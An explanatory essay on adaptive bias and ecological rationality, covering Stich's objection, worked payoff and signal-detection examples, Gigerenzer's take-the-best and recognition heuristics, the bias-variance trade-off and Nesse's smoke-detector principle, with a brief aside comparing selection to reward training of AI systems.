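# Adaptive bias and ecological rationality: when selection does not favour accurate beliefs

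## Does selection reward true belief? The question up to 1990

An adaptive bias is a tendency in perception or judgment that makes an organism less accurate but helps it survive and reproduce. Ecological rationality is the idea that how good a decision rule is depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. Both ideas bear on whether natural selection produces creatures with accurate beliefs or only creatures that act well. Selection makes inherited traits more common when they raise fitness (the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave). The question now matters for AI systems too, because developers shape many of them by scoring what they do.

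For a long time, the common presumption was that selection rewards true belief. A creature with false beliefs walks off cliffs and eats the wrong plants, so its line should die out. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, gave the presumption its best-known wording when he wrote that creatures whose inductions always fail show "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Quine wanted to explain why generalising from past cases works at all. To generalise, an animal must already treat some things as alike. Quine thought this inborn sense of similarity was presumably a product of selection, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities well enough for simple predictions to succeed.

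Daniel Dennett came to a similar view by studying how people explain one another. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that we predict what a person or an animal will do by treating it as a rational agent and crediting it with the beliefs it ought to have. These are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination, a lie or a trick of the light, and even then it grows out of many true ones. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) list Dennett's own early work and that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor among the places where the presumption appears. Fodor still held it in 2000, when he denied that biology suggests any proper function for cognition "other than the fixation of true beliefs" (quoted in Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009, *Adaptive rationality*).

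By the late 1980s some writers doubted that selection rewards true belief. Patricia Churchland wrote in 1987 that nervous systems exist mainly to get the parts of the body where they should be, and that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost", a line that Haselton and colleagues quote. In the same year Dennett allowed that an animal might do better if it wrongly believed that it could not beat certain rivals.

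### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich made the fullest attack on this presumption in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). He began by setting out the reasoning that seemed to lie behind it. True beliefs generally help an organism to cope, so selection will favour ways of inferring that generally yield true beliefs. Such ways of inferring are rational, and humans are the product of a very long period of selection, so humans must infer rationally. This conclusion mattered in 1985 because psychologists had been collecting evidence against it. In one puzzle about which cards to uncover to check a rule, only five of 128 university students gave the right answer. If the argument from selection was sound, the psychologists had to be misreading their data.

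Stich rejected both premises. His evidence against the claim that selection favours inference that yields true beliefs came from experiments on rats. John Garcia and co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not develop an aversion to the cage or to the size of the food pellets. They behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill. In the laboratory this belief is false, since the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspected that such beliefs are mostly false in the wild too, because rats probably catch most of their acute illnesses from viruses and bacteria that are not carried in food. He knew of no studies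 that would settle the matter, but he argued that, if his guess was correct, it would not puzzle anyone who studies natural selection.

One might object that an aversion is not a belief. Stich replied that selection could just as well produce real inferences that are usually wrong but "right when it counts most". That seems possible, but his reply leaves open whether it has happened. Richard Feldman, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, complained that some of Stich's criticisms relied on unsubstantiated readings of the psychological experiments. He still agreed that selection need not favour reliable strategies, and added that even if rational strategies are advantageous, it does not follow that humans use them. Selection can only work on variants that arise. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* illustrates this with an example from an earlier work on animal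 behaviour: zebras have no machine guns to repel lions.

Stich uses the example of a toad to argue against the other premise, that reliable inference is rational inference. The toad learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet it will keep swallowing BBs (airgun pellets) rolled past it until it is full of them. Its rule for what to eat is generally reliable in the environments where toads evolved, but it fails badly where some of the small moving things are metal.

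In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich gave the objection the form that later writers usually cite, in a passage that McKay and Dennett reproduce. An omnivore with many kinds of food available has to judge whether a given kind is poisonous. A false alarm (treating safe food as poisonous) makes it forgo some good food, while a miss (treating poisonous food as safe) risks illness or death. A rule that leans heavily towards "poisonous" may therefore be wrong more often than a balanced rule and still leave the animal with more offspring.

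### A food that is occasionally poisonous

Suppose an animal finds a thousand berries of one kind, fifty of them poisonous. Each harmless berry it eats adds one unit of fitness, each poisonous one subtracts a hundred, and uneaten berries have no effect. A first taste gives some indication of whether a berry is poisonous.

| First taste | Harmless | Poisonous | Share poisonous | Fitness from eating them all |
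|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly bitter | 10 | 30 | 75% | −2,990 |
| Slightly bitter | 590 | 19 | 3.1% | −1,310 |
| Sweet | 350 | 1 | 0.3% | +250 |

A bold animal believes that only strongly bitter berries are poisonous and eats the rest. It makes 30 mistakes, of which 10 are false alarms and 20 are misses. A cautious animal believes that all bitter berries are poisonous. It makes 601 mistakes, all but one of them false alarms, and is wrong more often than it is right. Yet the bold animal ends with a loss of 1,060 units, while the cautious one gains 250.

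A payoff table in Roche and Sober gives the general form. Let p be the probability that a berry is poisonous, e₁ the chance of missing a poisonous one and e₂ the chance of a false alarm over a harmless one. Let b₁ and b₂ be what the animal gains by being right instead of wrong in each case. Compared with an animal that never errs, it loses on average

p·b₁·e₁ + (1 − p)·b₂·e₂

per berry. With p = 0.05, b₁ = 100 and b₂ = 1, the bold animal loses about 2.0 units and the cautious one about 0.7. So the presumption is right about perfection: if perfect judgment were available at no cost, nothing would beat it. Among imperfect animals, selection acts on the weighted sum, and an animal can lower that sum while raising the plain count of its mistakes.

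But an animal can be just as cautious without a false belief. Suppose a third animal's beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events occur. It gives a slightly bitter berry a 3% chance of being poisonous, and about 3% of such berries are. It still refuses the berry, because 97 chances of gaining one unit do not make up for three chances of losing a hundred. (With these payoffs, its action threshold, the lowest probability of poison at which refusing is the better bet, is about one in a hundred.) This animal eats exactly what the cautious animal eats and finishes with the same 250 units. McKay and Dennett raise this difficulty for Stich's example. The omnivore might stay agnostic about the food and leave it alone, much as a person who looks both ways on an empty road believes only that a car might be coming.

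Stich's case therefore shows only that selection can favour cautious behaviour, and false belief is just one way of producing that. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot separate two animals that behave alike in every situation they meet. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* formalises this point by modelling an organism as a policy that assigns an action to each signal from the environment. It proves that the policy with the highest expected reproduction picks, for each signal, the action with the best expected result given that signal. Such an organism behaves as if it held probabilities and revised them correctly in light of evidence, though it may not actually hold any. An animal with calibrated beliefs and one with false beliefs may behave alike until circumstances change. In a famine, when a harmless berry might be worth five units, the calibrated animal would start to eat the slightly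 bitter berries, while an animal convinced that they are poisonous would go hungry.

In the early 1990s, the philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism (roughly, the view that there is no God or anything like God) has reason to distrust their own faculties, and therefore naturalism itself. Such arguments depend on the premise, stated in an essay from the Evangelical Philosophical Society, that selection directly tests only behaviour and that false beliefs serve as well as true ones if the behaviour is adaptive.

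There is a further complication, which is that a creature can avoid error by making very few distinctions. An encoding is a mapping from states of the world to the internal states that stand for them, and encodings can be coarse or fine. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that live among flies and pellets. One has a single internal state for "fly or pellet". It is never wrong, and it eats every pellet. The other has a separate state for each and sometimes confuses them, but it declines whatever it takes for a pellet. Write s₁ and s₂ for how common flies and pellets are, b for the benefit of a fly, c for the cost of a pellet, e₁ for the chance of taking a fly for a pellet and e₂ for the reverse. The error-prone frog is fitter whenever

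c·s₂·(1 − e₂) > b·s₁·e₁,

that is, when the harm it avoids exceeds the food it loses. If pellets are five times as common as flies, and one pellet does forty times as much harm as a fly does good, the condition holds even for a frog that mistakes each for the other nine times in ten. That extreme is a little artificial (such a frog would do better still to leave both alone), but the inequality also holds for frogs that are mostly right. Freedom from error is thus a poor measure of how much a creature's beliefs tell it about the world.

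### Three meanings of "bias"

Much of the later dispute comes from confusing two meanings of "bias". A belief bias is a systematic difference between the probabilities someone assigns and those the evidence supports, such as an animal's certainty that a slightly bitter berry is poisonous. An action bias is a habit of making one kind of error more often than another. The calibrated animal has a strong action bias, with 600 false alarms for every miss, but no belief bias. An experimenter who finds only that people play safe has found an action bias, and needs separate evidence of what they think the odds are before drawing conclusions about their beliefs.

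In the theory of prediction, statistical bias is the part of a model's error that comes from its wrong assumptions, while variance is the part that comes from its sensitivity to the particular sample it learned from. Suppose an animal has tasted four berries from a bush and assumes that all the others are the same. The assumption is false and adds statistical bias, but it also keeps one odd berry from changing the forecast too much, so the forecast may be more accurate.

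### Why selection might stop short of accuracy

Selection might fail to produce accurate beliefs for three reasons. The first is that some errors do more harm than others, as with the berries. The second is that data are scarce: an animal learns about most things from a handful of encounters, and a rule that fits every detail of those encounters will also fit details that were due to chance. Statisticians call this over-fitting. Roche and Sober use the theory of over-fitting to explain why a simple model that allows for some error often predicts better than a complex one that allows for none. This risk is also the main argument for heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information.

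The remaining reason is that an organism has limited capacity or few tasks. While defending the presumption, Dennett noted that people do not normally learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, though they could easily find it out if it interested them. Stretch receptors in the muscles are a more radical case. They have to register stretch finely over several orders of magnitude, and they do so by shifting their sensitivity as needed. According to work by Kathleen Akins that McKay and Dennett describe, no other part of the nervous system need keep a record of the current setting. The same signal can then stand for different amounts of stretch at different times, and the animal still moves perfectly well.

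These reasons differ in how strongly they count against accurate beliefs. When one kind of error does more harm than another, an animal can still hold accurate beliefs and act on them cautiously. An animal with too little data or capacity may be unable to form accurate beliefs, and one with few tasks may have no use for them.

### The same question about AI

In reward training, also called reinforcement learning, a developer scores an AI system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles natural selection mainly because both act on behaviour, and the accuracy of whatever produces the behaviour matters only through its effects. A system that earns high reward may therefore have acquired a world model, meaning internal information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to its actions, or it may rely on something like the toad's rule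 for what to eat, which works only in familiar surroundings. The comparison is loose in two important respects. Many modern systems learn to predict large amounts of text before reward training begins, so they already have a good deal of information that did not come from rewards for action. Developers can also change the scoring, for example by penalising confident false statements that had earned high scores, whereas nobody sets the rewards for a rat in the wild.

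## Simple rules that predict better by ignoring information, from 1996

In the berry example, an animal could do better by making more mistakes, because some mistakes did far more harm than others. Suppose instead that all mistakes are equally harmful and the only aim is to be right as often as possible. From the mid-1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institutes in Munich and later Berlin, argued with a number of colleagues that even then, when data are scarce, the best judge is often not the one who uses all the evidence and understands how it fits together.

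Gigerenzer's group built on the work of Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that people settle for a good-enough option because finding the best one is usually impossible. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used heuristics mainly to explain errors of reasoning, and the word came to suggest a shortcut that saves effort but is less accurate than a full calculation. Gigerenzer's group claimed that heuristics can be more accurate. In a less-is-more effect, using less information or computation gives better predictions, so a person would do worse with the full calculation even if it took no effort.

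### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described a rule for deciding which of two objects has more of something. Their test question was which of two German cities has the larger population. The person making the judgment does not know the answer but does know some yes-or-no facts about the cities, which psychologists call cues. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of right answers it gives in the cases where it gives any answer:

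v = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right city and W the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, do not count.

A person who uses the rule, take-the-best, proceeds as follows.

1. If only one of the two cities is familiar, choose it. If neither is, guess.
2. If both are familiar, recall what the cue with the highest validity says about each.
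3. If one city has the feature and the other does not (or might not), stop looking and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go on to the next-best cue and do the same. If the cues run out, guess.

Being the national capital has a validity of 100%, but it separates only about 2% of pairs. The next most valid cues are having hosted an exposition (91%), having a top-league team (87%) and being on the Intercity rail line (78%). If a person recognises both cities, neither is the capital and only one has hosted an exposition, the person chooses that city and looks no further, even if the other has a football team, an Intercity station and a university. Psychologists call such a rule non-compensatory, because no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one.

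Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anything from none to all of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and who knew varying amounts about the ones they recognised. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 possible questions, using either take-the-best or one of five rules that use every cue. The most demanding of the five, multiple regression, weights the cues, allowing for overlap between them, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known populations. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best gave 65.8% right answers and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best needed about six of a possible twenty pieces of information per question.

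This contest was less conclusive than it looks. The regression weights came from the same cities that supplied the questions, so the contest tested how well regression fit known cases, not how well it predicted new ones. Two of the other methods scored clearly worse, at about 62%, because they sometimes chose an unfamiliar city over a familiar one. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them always choose the familiar city, as take-the-best does.

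### Describing old cases and predicting new ones

A better test, called cross-validation, is to fit each rule to one part of the data and score it on the rest. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this with twenty data sets, on topics such as school dropout rates, house prices and how long mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages. In the table, tallying means choosing the object with more cues in its favour, and the minimalist rule is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

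| Rule | Cues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known cases best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new ones, while that of each simple rule fell four. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences to predict how take-the-best would do. Experienced decision theorists consistently put it five to ten points behind regression, and nobody guessed that it would be ahead.

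Regression may be easy to beat, though. In 2003 Chater and co-workers compared take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that match new cases to remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best equalled or beat them when the training sample was no more than 40% of the cities, but it fell behind on larger samples. Brighton later objected that the test cases included the training cases, which favours any method that fits old data closely. Without this overlap, take-the-best predicted city sizes better than all its rivals at every sample size, and Gigerenzer and Brighton report that results on the other data sets were mostly similar.

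Studies in business have found similar results. In one that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, fourteen sophisticated investment models used ten years of stock data to calculate how to divide money among several funds. Dividing the money equally ranked first of the fifteen methods on one measure of returns, second on turnover and fifth on a measure that compares returns with risk.

The margins over the twenty data sets are fairly small, and the tests cover only one kind of task, a choice between two objects. The original study also reduced continuous measurements to "high" and "low" by splitting them at the median, as Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) note in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. This discarded detail before the methods were compared, and regression could have made the most use of it.

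### Why a wrong but stable model can win

The explanation lies in how prediction error breaks down. Let h be the true average value of what someone wants to predict, and let an actual observation be y = h + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero. A learner fits a model to a sample and predicts f. Another sample would have produced another f, so write m for the average of f over all samples of that size. Then

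y − f = (h − m) + (m − f) + ε.

Now square both sides and average. The cross-terms vanish, because m − f and ε each average zero and neither depends on the other. This leaves

average of (y − f)² = (h − m)² + average of (f − m)² + average of ε²,

or, in words, expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise. Nothing can be done about the noise. A learner can reduce the other two, but steps that reduce one often increase the other.

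For example, suppose that the bushes in a bird's home valley carry 20 berries on average. The bird moves to a valley where the average is 22, with a standard deviation of 6 between bushes. If it keeps expecting 20, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is zero. If it instead expects the average of the n bushes it has seen in the new valley, its bias is zero and its variance is 36/n. After four bushes that variance is 9, so the bird forecasts better by keeping the false figure. The two methods are equally accurate after nine bushes. After 36, using the new average is much more accurate, with a variance of 1 compared with a squared bias of 4 for the old figure.

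Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict other days. A polynomial of higher degree can have more bends. Each increase in degree brought the curve closer to the sampled days, but the error on new days fell to its lowest at degree four and then rose. A curve of degree twelve has thirteen adjustable numbers, some of which fit warm and cold spells that don't help predict the other days.

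Nobody knows the true curve for London, so bias and variance can't be measured separately there. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a place whose temperatures followed a curve of degree three, and took noisy samples of 30 days from it. A degree-two curve predicted better than a degree-ten curve, even though only the degree-ten curve is flexible enough to match the true curve exactly. The degree-ten curves were right on average across many samples, but an animal has only one sample to act on.

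Accurate predictions need not come from a realistic model. This argument does not depend on some errors being more harmful than others, since Gigerenzer's group defends take-the-best on the grounds that it gets more answers right. Selection for right answers may still fail to produce an accurate picture of how things are connected. Correlations between the cues for the German cities range from −0.25 to 0.54, yet a person using take-the-best does well while treating each cue as if the others did not exist. This case against realism weakens as experience accumulates, at least for models of this size (very large neural networks are harder to judge).

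### Which environments suit which rule

Take-the-best does as well as the best weighted sum when the cues fall off steeply in importance. Suppose the weighted sum gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so even together they cannot outweigh the first, and each later weight also exceeds the sum of those after it. The two methods therefore give the same answer whenever at least one cue differs between the options. If the weights are nearly equal, two or three weaker cues can easily outweigh the strongest, and tallying comes closer to the weighted sum.

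Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved a related condition in 2006, which Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise. A cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v) of being correct, and these odds multiply if the cues are independent once the right answer is fixed. Validities of 90%, 75% and 60% give odds of 9, 3 and 1.5. When the first cue favours one city and the other two favour its rival, the odds are 9 to 4.5 in favour of the first city, so following the first cue and ignoring the rest is right. Validities of 80%, 75% and 70% give odds of 4, 3 and about 2.3. The two weaker cues together then outweigh the first by 7 to 4, and a person using take-the-best will be wrong in seven out of eleven such cases.

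The rules give the same answer to many questions. One city dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Take-the-best, tallying and any sum with positive weights will all choose the dominant city. Where dominance is common, a simple rule can do only slightly worse than a weighted sum, because the rules can differ only on pairs whose cues conflict.

Redundant cues also help take-the-best. If two cues largely repeat each other, the second adds little, but regression still has to divide the weight between them, and in a small sample that division depends largely on chance. Tallying does well with redundant cues too, and according to early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, it is competitive with regression if the quantity is also hard to predict (the best weighted sum explains no more than half of its variation) and there are at most ten objects per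 cue.

Which method predicts better can depend on the size of the training sample. Parpart and colleagues reused the house-price data, which cover 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted new comparisons better than regression after training on 20 comparisons between houses, but regression did better after training on 100.

Any one of these conditions alone is a weak guide to which rule will win. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments and compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version, which recalculates each cue's validity in light of the cues already checked. In one environment, every cue was always right when it separated two objects, but some cues separated more pairs than others, and take-the-best predicted better. In the other, the cues were uncorrelated and fell off steeply in importance. That should have suited take-the-best perfectly, but it predicted worse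 than the greedy version. Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, and nearly all of the difference came from variance. This does not quite fit the paper's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, because take-the-best won in the first environment through lower variance.

### When recognising fewer names helps

The first step of take-the-best can produce a less-is-more effect by itself, for a different reason. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, call this step the recognition heuristic. Someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that the recognised one scores higher. This works when ignorance is not random. Newspapers, for instance, mention large cities more often than small ones, so an unfamiliar name probably belongs to a smaller city. Norway rats similarly prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath,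 even if that rat is ill.

Suppose there are N cities and a person recognises n of them. Let α be the recognition validity, meaning how often the recognised city is the larger when the person recognises only one. Let β be the knowledge validity, meaning how often the person is right when both are familiar. There are n(N − n) pairs with one familiar city, (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 with none and n(n − 1)/2 with two. The person guesses when neither is familiar, so the expected number of right answers is

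α·n(N − n) + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β·n(n − 1)/2,

out of N(N − 1)/2 questions.

With 100 cities there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair is one question. Suppose that α, the accuracy when one name is familiar, is 0.8, and that β, the accuracy when both are, is 0.6. A person who recognises 50 cities faces 2,500 questions with one familiar name and gets 2,000 of them right. On average, they also get 612.5 of the 1,225 questions with no familiar name right by guessing, and 735 of the 1,225 with two familiar names. The total is 3,347.5, or 67.6%. A person who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic and scores 60%, while one who recognises none scores 50%. The best number to recognise is about 60, which gives 68.1%.

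Suppose someone who recognises all 100 cities forgets one. They used to answer each of the 99 questions involving that city correctly with probability β, and now they do so with probability α. Their chances on the other questions stay the same, so forgetting the city helps whenever α is greater than β. Goldstein and Gigerenzer derive the same condition using calculus.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same as a person learns more names, which is unlikely. To check how much this matters, Goldstein and Gigerenzer had a program learn German cities in order of how many of 67 Chicago students had heard of them, along with two good cues about each city. The program still gave fewer right answers when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised only 23. With nine cues the effect was much smaller, although some states of partial ignorance still produced more right answers than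 complete knowledge.

The model treats recognition as all or nothing, so someone who has heard of every city cannot use the fact that they have heard of some far more often than others. Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, list a separate rule for this situation, which is to choose the name that one recognises faster. The well-informed person does worse in the calculation partly because the model excludes this kind of knowledge.

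The evidence from real people is suggestive but thin. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. All the Germans correctly said San Diego, compared with about two-thirds of the Americans, but this is a single question. In a larger study they cite, 50 Turkish students who knew very little about the teams forecast English football results almost as well as 54 British students did (63% against 66%).

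### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They use Bayesian inference, in which a learner begins with a prior (how probable each possibility seems before the data come in) and revises it as evidence arrives. Their first model builds on ridge regression, a method that chooses cue weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

The first term measures how badly the weighted cues in X fit the outcomes y. The second penalises large weights, and the number θ sets how heavily. With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. A positive θ amounts to a prior belief that the weights are probably close to zero, which strengthens as θ grows. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows the direction of each cue. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and the data influence them less. The weights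 also become equal relative to each other, because nothing is left to distinguish the cues. Only relative weights matter when choosing between two objects, so in the limit the learner is tallying, or simply counting cues.

In their second model, the prior affects how the learner treats correlations between cues. When the prior is infinitely strong, the learner ignores these correlations and weights each cue by its own validity. If the learner then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal, the result is take-the-best. Ordinary regression and the heuristics are thus at opposite ends of a scale of prior strength. Parpart and colleagues tested many strengths along this scale on the same twenty data sets. With both models, an intermediate strength predicted best in every data set.

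The example of the bird in the new valley shows why. After four bushes, the expected squared error is 4 for the old figure and 9 for the sample average, leaving out the noise that affects both. The old figure is the better choice if the bird has to pick one, but the bird can do better by combining them. If it gives the sample average a weight of k and the old figure a weight of 1 − k, the expected squared error is 4(1 − k)² + 9k². This is lowest at k = 4/13, where it is about 2.8. Even an equal mixture gives 3.25, which is lower than the error of either figure alone.

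The same simulations suggest why regression does poorly on small samples. Regression predicted better than tallying in the first model, where the learner knows the direction of each cue. The familiar less-is-more results returned when the methods also had to learn the directions. A small sample can make a helpful cue look harmful, and regression is then likely to give it a negative weight.

Gigerenzer's group can accept much of this. Brighton and Gigerenzer had already cited ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by using a deliberately wrong model. They differ from Parpart and colleagues over what it means to have the right prior. In *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, Brighton (2020) argues that most uncertainty in the natural world cannot be quantified, so researchers should ask which procedures predict well, because optimality is no longer a meaningful goal.

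This reply is partly right, because the best mixture for the bird depends on how much the valleys differ, which the bird does not know. If the true average were 20.5 instead of 22, the old figure would have an error of 0.25, and an equal mixture would have one of 2.3. Parpart and colleagues' curves show that each data set has a good intermediate setting, but not that a learner with only ten comparisons could find it. Experience with many similar tasks, or selection, might provide that setting. The claim that discarding information is the best possible policy therefore seems wrong, but a simple rule could still plausibly beat the other methods available to a creature.

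### Do people use these rules?

In their 1996 contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed that people reason by take-the-best and tested only how well they would do. There is more direct evidence that people use the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students pairs of large German cities and separately asked which names they recognised. When students recognised only one city of a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, and individual students ranged from 73% to 100%.

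Such agreement is weak evidence about how the students were thinking. People often know other things about a city they recognise, many of which also suggest that it is large, so someone who weighed everything they knew would usually choose the same city. In a further experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught participants which cities had top-league football teams, and most participants still chose a familiar city that they knew had none over an unfamiliar one. This is a stronger test, but an unfamiliar city probably has no such team either, so the new fact gave participants little reason to change their minds.

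Parpart and colleagues raise the same doubt about heuristics in general. Simple rules may match people's choices only because they closely resemble a more sophisticated method that the brain actually uses. Or the intermediate methods may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case heuristics would be useful mainly because they save effort. That is the view Gigerenzer's group set out to replace.

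Counting the cues a person looks up understates the work that take-the-best requires, because the person must first know which cues are best. Calculating the order for the German cities means checking nine cues on each of 3,403 pairs, or 30,627 checks. Using the order improved predictions on the twenty data sets, where take-the-best predicted 71% of new cases correctly and the minimalist rule, which does not use the order, predicted 65%. People may learn a rough order from others or over many years. For unfamiliar problems, Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a variant in which a person stops as soon as two cues point to the same object. They cite experiments in which a substantial proportion of people did this while the problem was new.

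People may also use a complex method badly. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (2022) fitted Bayesian and heuristic models separately to each participant's judgments in a task where some balls were rare and others common. One of the Bayesian models allowed for people who give rare balls too much or too little weight. Such a person uses all the evidence but still errs in a consistent direction, so more complex reasoning does not guarantee less bias.

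## False alarms as good design: the smoke-detector principle, 2001 to 2019

In Gigerenzer's contests, every wrong answer counted equally. But when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with the berries, an animal may do best with an alarm that is wrong nearly every time it goes off. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke-detector principle, because people put up with a detector that reacts to burnt toast so that it will reliably react to a fire. Nesse traces the first clear statement of the principle to *Why We Get Sick*, a 1994 book he wrote with the biologist George Williams, and he devoted a paper to it in 2001.

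### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that danger is present. Let C_FA be what a false alarm costs compared with staying put, and C_miss what a miss costs compared with having acted. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and not acting is a mistake with probability p. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

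The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which the animal should act. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/101, as it did for the berries.

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse considers an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Panic flight uses 300 kilocalories whether or not there is a lion, and an impala that stays put and is attacked loses 300,000 on average. If flight gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 300/300,000, or one in a thousand. The same formula gives this threshold as 300/(300 + 299,700), because a miss loses 299,700 kilocalories more than a timely flight.

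Nesse concluded that, out of 1,000 flights at this threshold, 999 would be false alarms, and has recalled not believing the calculation at first. The figure is right for noises that only just reach the threshold. But the impala also runs from louder noises, and a larger share of those come from lions. Nesse (2018) overlooks this in *The smoke detector principle* when he moves from a threshold of 1% to the claim that 99% of responses will be false. The true share of false alarms depends on how often the impala hears noises of each loudness.

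### From probabilities to cues

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the middle of the twentieth century, supplies the missing part. Let q be the base rate, meaning the share of noises that come from predators, and let x be the loudness of a noise. Write f₁(x) for how common that loudness is among predators' noises and f₀(x) for how common it is among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a noise of loudness x comes from a predator are

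[q / (1 − q)] · [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The animal should run when these odds exceed C_FA/C_miss, which is the action threshold expressed as odds. It should therefore run when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > β, where β = [(1 − q) / q] · [C_FA / C_miss].

Suppose that both kinds of noise follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmless noises average 0 while predators' noises average d. The ratio on the left is then exp(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives a cut-off, the loudness above which the animal should run:

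x* = d/2 + (ln β)/d.

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term raises the cut-off when danger is rare and lowers it when misses are very harmful.

If predators make 1% of the noises, a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the two averages lie two standard deviations apart, then β = 99 × 1/100 = 0.99 and the cut-off is 0.995. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 noises, 100 of them from predators, with the harm from one false alarm set at one unit.

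| Policy | Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | none | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Make the fewest mistakes | 3.30 | 90.3 | 5 | 95 | 9,033 |
| Pay the lowest cost | 0.995 | 15.7 | 1,583 | 1,599 | 3,157 |
| Always run | none | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Under the policy that minimises total losses, the animal runs from about 84% of predators and 16% of harmless noises. Harmless noises are so much more common that about 19 in 20 alarms are false. An animal that minimises mistakes makes about one seventeenth as many mistakes, but it ignores nine in ten predators and its losses are nearly three times as large. Those losses are only slightly smaller than those of an animal that never runs.

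The cautious animal is not especially jumpy. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, a model of how prey evolve to process cues, labels prey "gullible" if their cut-off lies below the midpoint and "fastidious" if it lies above. Here the midpoint is 1, so the animal is almost exactly neutral. The rarity of predators and the cost of a miss happen to cancel out, and the false alarms pile up simply because there are 99 harmless noises for every dangerous one. (Whether such an animal believes anything false is a separate question.)

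If predators made 10% of the noises, the cut-off would drop to about −0.2, and the animal would run from 58% of harmless noises. If the base rate stayed at its original value but sharper hearing put the averages four standard deviations apart, the animal would run from 98% of predators and only 2% of harmless noises. About 70% of its alarms would still be false, but its total losses from false alarms and missed predators would fall to about a seventh.

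The smoke-detector principle explains why false alarms are common, but Nesse's 2005 paper understates how much an animal still gains from better information about danger. In one of its examples, missing a danger is 1,000 times as harmful as responding, one cue in ten signals danger, and the averages for dangerous and harmless cues are two standard deviations apart. With the best cut-off, the animal responds to 91% of harmless cues, and 89% of all its responses are false alarms. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the best cut-off changes and the response rate to harmless cues falls to about 21%. Nesse writes that this wider separation improves matters "only a little" and leaves the cut-off and that response rate unchanged.

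### Defences that come in degrees

Vomiting and panic are more or less all-or-none. Fever, pain and coughing vary in strength, so the body has to regulate both when they occur and how strong they are. A little coughing clears much of what needs clearing, but coughing twice as much uses twice the energy for less than twice the benefit. Nesse's rule is to increase the defence until any further increase would do more harm than it prevents.

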